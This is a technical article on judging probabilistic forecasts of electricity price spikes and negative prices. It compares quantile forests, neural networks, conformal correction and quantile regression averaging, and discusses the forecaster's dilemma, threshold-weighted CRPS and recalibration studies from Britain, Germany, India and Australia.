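Each tree sorts past hours into small groups with a series of questions, such as whether forecast wind output was below a certain level. To forecast an hour tomorrow, the forest finds the matching group in every tree and weights each past price by how often it appears in those groups. It then takes the quantiles of these weighted prices. If past spikes have 8% of the weight, the 95% quantile is a spike price, as in the two-regime example.

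The forest therefore works much like a simulation that draws past prices from similar conditions. Like any resampling method, it can't produce a price above the highest in its data, which was 430 GBP/MWh at the start of 2025.

The network learns each quantile as a smooth function of its inputs by minimising pinball loss. Agrawal and O'Sullivan suggest that it had too few spikes to learn from, so its upper bound stayed near ordinary prices even in risky hours. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the two models had different fitting windows and inputs. The forest received forecast residual load directly, while the network received only the separate forecasts needed to calculate it.

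The models also relied on different information. Removing the wind forecasts raised the forest's pinball loss by 38.1% and the network's by 18.7%, whereas removing gas prices raised the forest's by only 1.9% and the network's by 20.0%. Gas prices help predict the usual price level but are much less useful for predicting which evening will be short of supply.

### Moving every bound alike

Agrawal and O'Sullivan then tried to fix the network's intervals with conformal correction. They pooled past forecast errors from all hours of the day and shifted each bound by a single amount. A static version used errors from the second half of 2024 throughout the test. A rolling version recalculated the shift every day from the latest 60 days of errors.

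| Network's 90% interval | Coverage, all hours | Average width (GBP/MWh) | Interval score | Prices above 200 GBP/MWh contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 6 of 52 |
| Static correction | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 6 of 52 |
| Rolling correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 10 of 52 |

Only 4.7% of prices were above the upper bound, already fewer than the intended 5%, so there was little reason for the correction to raise it much. A larger shift would have helped little in spike hours. Raising a bound from 120 to 125 GBP/MWh would still leave a price of 300 outside the interval, and raising every upper bound by 180 would make the intervals too wide to be useful in ordinary hours.

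QRA can raise the bound in selected hours because the forest's forecast is one of its inputs. Suppose it weights the network's 95% quantile by 0.4 and the forest's by 0.6. If those quantiles are 70 and 75 GBP/MWh on a windy night, the combined bound is 73, and if they are 140 and 260 on a tight evening, it is 212. In the actual fits, the median weight was larger for the forest in both tails and for the network in the centre.

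The combination raised coverage in hours priced above 200 GBP/MWh from 12% to 65% with almost no change in average width. This doesn't show that QRA is generally better than conformal prediction for spikes, because QRA used the forest, while the conformal correction was applied only to the network. A fairer comparison would also apply the correction to the forest. The study also didn't test conformal methods that scale the correction by predicted volatility or calibrate tight hours separately, which could raise the upper bound more when a spike is likely.

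### What a perfect forecast would cover

It is tempting to read 65% or 71% as a shortfall from 90%. But a perfect forecast need not contain 90% of the prices above 200 GBP/MWh. Let r be the probability of such a price given everything the forecaster knows in advance. If r is below 5%, the correct upper bound is below 200, and the interval misses every price above 200. If r is between 5% and 95%, the correct bound is above 200 and the price exceeds it with a probability of 5%. The share of prices above 200 inside the interval is then

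1 − 0.05/r.

| Probability of a price above 200 | Coverage of those prices by a perfect 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0% |
| 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

Neither the forest's 71% coverage of spikes nor the network's 12% is enough on its own to show miscalibration. A perfect forecaster's intervals would contain 90% of spikes only if each spike had a 50% probability. They would contain 71% if each had a probability of about 17%, and 12% if each had a probability of 5.7%.

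Agrawal and O'Sullivan's review lists an earlier British test of bootstrapped quantiles by Haben and colleagues. The spike in that 2019 test exceeded every model's 95% quantile, but here too, a single missed spike is weak evidence about calibration.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can reward bad ones. In their simulation, each outcome is normal with a mean that changes from case to case and a variance of 2/3. Over all cases, the outcomes have a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster knows the mean in each case, an unconditional forecaster always issues the standard normal, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the correct mean every time. The coverage figures below follow from these distributions, and the scores are from the paper:

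| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval, all cases | Coverage, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 48% | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 90% | 0% | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 8% | 65% | 2.05 | 0.79 |

On the highest outcomes, the extremist forecaster has better coverage and CRPS than the perfect forecaster, although the extremist's intervals miss 92% of all outcomes. The dilemma is that when forecasts are judged only after extreme events, a forecaster does best by always predicting an extreme event.

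The problem also arises with real data. When Lerch and colleagues scored forecasts of US inflation only in quarters when inflation was high, all four models seemed to forecast inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite this work and fixed their thresholds of 150 and 200 GBP/MWh before looking at the test year. That prevents them from choosing a threshold that favours one model, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because which hours count still depends on the realised price. Lerch and colleagues advise against any grouping by outcome, though grouping by the forecast is sound.

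### Scores that use every hour

Pinball loss at the 95% quantile avoids the dilemma because it is averaged over ordinary hours as well as spikes. A constant upper bound of 620 GBP/MWh, the highest price of 2025, would have covered every spike, but its average loss would have been 27.0. The average loss was 1.22 for the forest, 1.39 for the network, 1.15 for each of the two QRA combinations and 1.70 for LEAR-QRA.

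The forest therefore had the better upper bound by a proper score, using information available before the auction. This is stronger evidence against the network than its 12% coverage, because it shows that the spikes were at least partly predictable. The forest's intervals were only 4.1 GBP/MWh wider on average, so it must have raised its upper bound mostly in the hours when spikes occurred.

The network's intervals contained 87% of negative prices, and the forest's contained 70%. Over the whole year, however, both models had a pinball loss of 1.17 at the 5% quantile, so the network's lower bound was no better overall.

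A threshold-weighted CRPS puts the emphasis on extreme prices without discarding the other hours. It multiplies the squared difference inside the CRPS integral by a weight w(x) for each price level x:

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

For spikes, w(x) can be 1 above 200 GBP/MWh and 0 below. According to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), this is the most widely used of the threshold-weighted scores. Suppose the price will be 300 with a probability of 20% and 80 otherwise. Three forecasts would score as follows:

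| Forecast probability of 300 | Score if the price is 80 | Score if the price is 300 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 80 |

A forecaster who always predicts a spike looks perfect if only spike days are scored, but the correct forecast scores best over all days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) explains that the score penalises any probability placed above the threshold when the outcome stays at or below it. In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at the 95% quantile, the perfect forecast again scored best, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist forecast. The unconditional forecast scored 0.019, so the score separated it only weakly from the perfect one.

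A very high threshold makes the score misleading. No British price in 2025 exceeded 620 GBP/MWh, so with a threshold of 700, a model that gave no probability to prices above 700 would get a perfect score of zero. Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores can then favour the forecast with the lighter tail even when the heavier tail is correct. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one model's score fell to zero when the threshold was above the whole range of its forecasts. It is therefore sensible to report the ordinary CRPS as well, and to choose a threshold that a fair number of prices exceed.

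### Grouping hours by what was known

Coverage tests can focus on risky hours without using the realized price, for example by selecting hours with a high forecast residual load or a small reserve margin.

The network's intervals contained 51% of all prices above 150 GBP/MWh in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, 40.3% of prices were above 150 in hours with a forecast residual load of at least 30 GW. If that share was the same in 2025, a perfect interval would contain at least about 88% of the prices above 150 in those hours, because it would miss no more than 5% of all prices in those hours on the high side. The network's lower coverage would then be clear evidence of miscalibration if most of the prices above 150 came in hours of high residual load. But Agrawal and O'Sullivan don't report coverage by residual load, and gas prices can change how often high residual load leads to a price above 150.

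The forecaster can also group hours by the upper bound. When the bound is above 200 GBP/MWh, prices should exceed it in 5% of hours. The forest missed 15 prices above 200, so if it is calibrated when its bound is above 200, it should have issued such a bound in no more than about 300 hours of the year. Counting these hours requires only the forecasts. A much larger number would mean that the forest raised the bound too often or too far.

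### Fifty-two hours are few

High prices tend to come in runs, so the 52 hours are probably not independent. If they were, the forest's 71% coverage would have a standard error of 6 percentage points. If instead each spike evening has five hours above 200 GBP/MWh, and hits on the same evening have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times as large and the 52 hours are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. A 95% confidence interval for the forest's coverage would then run from about 50% to 93%. The whole interval is far above the network's 12%, but it is too wide to rank the forest's 71% above QRA's 65%.

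High prices in 2025 were concentrated in January. In the week of 2 to 8 January, 13 prices were above 150 GBP/MWh. The intervals from the forest and the three-model QRA each contained 11 of them, while the network's contained 4. The difference in pinball loss may also depend on a small number of hours. At the 95% quantile, a bound 100 GBP/MWh higher reduces the loss by 95 in each hour when the price is above both bounds, so 16 such hours would account for the forest's whole advantage. Agrawal and O'Sullivan acknowledge that they did not calculate confidence intervals or test significance in the tails.

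Dependence matters for marginal coverage too, as *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) illustrates with hourly electricity demand in New England. If hours were exchangeable, coverage from n calibration hours and m test hours would have a standard error of

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)).

For the static correction of the British network, with 4,416 calibration hours and 8,759 test hours, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points if hours are independent. Its coverage of 91.2% would then be more than two standard errors above 90%. If hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 1.6 points, and the coverage is within one standard error of 90%.

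### Recalibrating forecasts of negative prices

It is possible to define calibration for a range of outcomes so that a perfect forecast passes. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, do this for any range I from a up to, but not including, b. They first rescale the predictive distribution F to that range:

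Fᴵ(x) = (F(x) − F(a))/(F(b) − F(a)).

The forecast is outcome-conditionally calibrated on I if it meets two conditions:

- P(Fᴵ(Y) ≤ u | Y in I) = u for every u from 0 to 1;
- P(Y in I) = E[F(b) − F(a)].

For negative prices, a is minus infinity and b is zero. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% probability of a negative price and a 2% probability of a price below −30 EUR/MWh. If the actual price is −30, the rescaled value is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The first condition, which concerns how far prices fall below zero, requires these values to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all hours with negative prices. The second requires the average forecast probability of a negative price to equal the actual share of hours with negative prices.

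This is different from containing 90% of negative prices. If every hour has a 3% chance of a negative price, a perfect 90% interval contains no negative prices, but the perfect predictive distribution still meets both conditions. A weakness of the definition is that issuing last year's distribution of prices for every hour can also meet both conditions, just as it can produce a flat PIT histogram.

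The recalibration method divides all possible prices into ranges. Within each range, it uses past rescaled values to correct the shape of the distribution. It then adjusts each range's probability to match how often prices fell in it, and joins the pieces into one distribution.

Wessel and Allen applied the method to German day-ahead prices from 2019 and 2020, with one range for negative prices and four for the rest. The forecasts came from neural networks that output the parameters of Johnson's SU distribution for each hour. Each week, Wessel and Allen re-estimated the corrections from the previous 182 days.

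| Method | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Expected ÷ actual number of negative prices | CRPS (EUR/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 0.97 | 2.67 |
| Outcome-conditional | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 1.05 | 2.70 |

The calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps between observed and ideal frequencies at ten levels. For negative prices, the typical gap fell from about 8 percentage points to about 2. The original forecasts predicted roughly the right number of negative prices but put them too far below zero, and ordinary recalibration did not correct this.

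The improvement came with a 1.9% worse CRPS. Wessel and Allen consider that negligible, but they don't report a score weighted towards negative prices, so it is unclear whether the forecasts of those prices became better overall or only better calibrated. The corrections also depend on few cases. If 2% of hours have negative prices, 182 days contain about 87 such hours, many on the same windy or sunny days.

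### Low prices in India

*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026) reports a similar gap between average coverage and coverage of low prices. The forecasts are of 15-minute prices in the Indian Energy Exchange's auction for renewable electricity from 1 January to 14 September 2026, none of which was negative. The model fits quantiles with boosted decision trees and shifts them by recent errors, pooled over all times of day. Its nominal 80% intervals contained 81.2% of all 24,672 prices, but only 64.0% of the 464 prices below 1,000 rupees/MWh.

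Coverage of 64.0% doesn't prove that the lower bound was wrong. An 80% interval leaves 10% of the probability on each side, so a perfect one would contain 1 − 0.10/r of the low prices, where r is the probability of a low price in each of those hours. That share is 64% if r is about 28%. Pratap notes that realised prices define the subset, and presents the result as a diagnostic.

The overall figure may also overstate coverage at lower prices, because 26% of the prices were at or just below the cap of 10,000 rupees/MWh. No price can be above an interval that extends to the cap. If the intervals contained all the prices at or just below the cap, they covered only about 75% of the rest.

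### How predictable are spikes?

The best possible coverage of spikes depends on how likely each one looked in advance. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated spike probabilities for the five regions of Australia's National Electricity Market, where prices change every five minutes. It defined the start of a spike as a price above 600 AUD/MWh after three consecutive prices at or below that level.

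The earlier models of Australian spikes that Lin and colleagues review also directly predict whether a spike will occur. Christensen and colleagues first treated spikes as events produced by hidden stress in the power system, and later used an autoregressive hazard model to estimate the probability of a spike in the next period. Others modelled links between regions, day-ahead probabilities of extreme prices, and clustering across days. The models' spike thresholds range from 100 AUD/MWh upwards and their forecast horizons differ, so the results are hard to compare.

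Lin and colleagues used a boosted-tree model to predict price spikes from 34 numeric inputs, including recent prices, the reserve margin and the market operator's price forecasts for the next hour. In a test from July 2022 to July 2024, a spike began within the next hour in 1% of cases. The model gave a random case that was followed by a spike a higher probability than a random case that was not 94% of the time. For spikes within 24 hours, this fell to 76%. Forecasting for the day-ahead auction is closer to the 24-hour task, but the model lacked the operator's forecasts beyond the next hour, which might have helped.

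Ranking cases correctly is easier than giving accurate probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a spike begins and 0 otherwise. The model's score was only about 16% better than that of a constant forecast equal to the actual frequency of spikes when forecasting one hour ahead, and about 14% better at 24 hours.

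The study mainly tested whether a language model could improve these forecasts by reading the operator's notices about outages and reserve shortages. For forecasts one hour ahead, adding the notices made the Brier score 0.7% worse. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, it improved the score by 1.65% over a control without text, but simple text-matching rules achieved almost the same gain, 1.47%. The language model was a small open model with nine billion parameters, so a stronger one might extract more from the notices.

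Lin and colleagues ran a final test on data from 15 August to 17 October 2026, with the models and hypotheses fixed beforehand. The period contained only five spikes, on three days, too few to settle whether the notices help. With alarm thresholds set in advance, the numeric model caught one of the five spikes and produced six false alarms. The operator's five-minute forecasts, converted to probabilities, caught two and produced 23 false alarms. At both horizons, every model had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast at the observed spike frequency, partly because spikes were much rarer than in the fitting period.

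The largest of the five began in New South Wales on 10 October, when the price jumped to 23,200 AUD/MWh. In the hour before, the numeric model's probability of a spike never exceeded 0.85%. If that probability was accurate given the available information, even a perfect 90% interval would have excluded the price.
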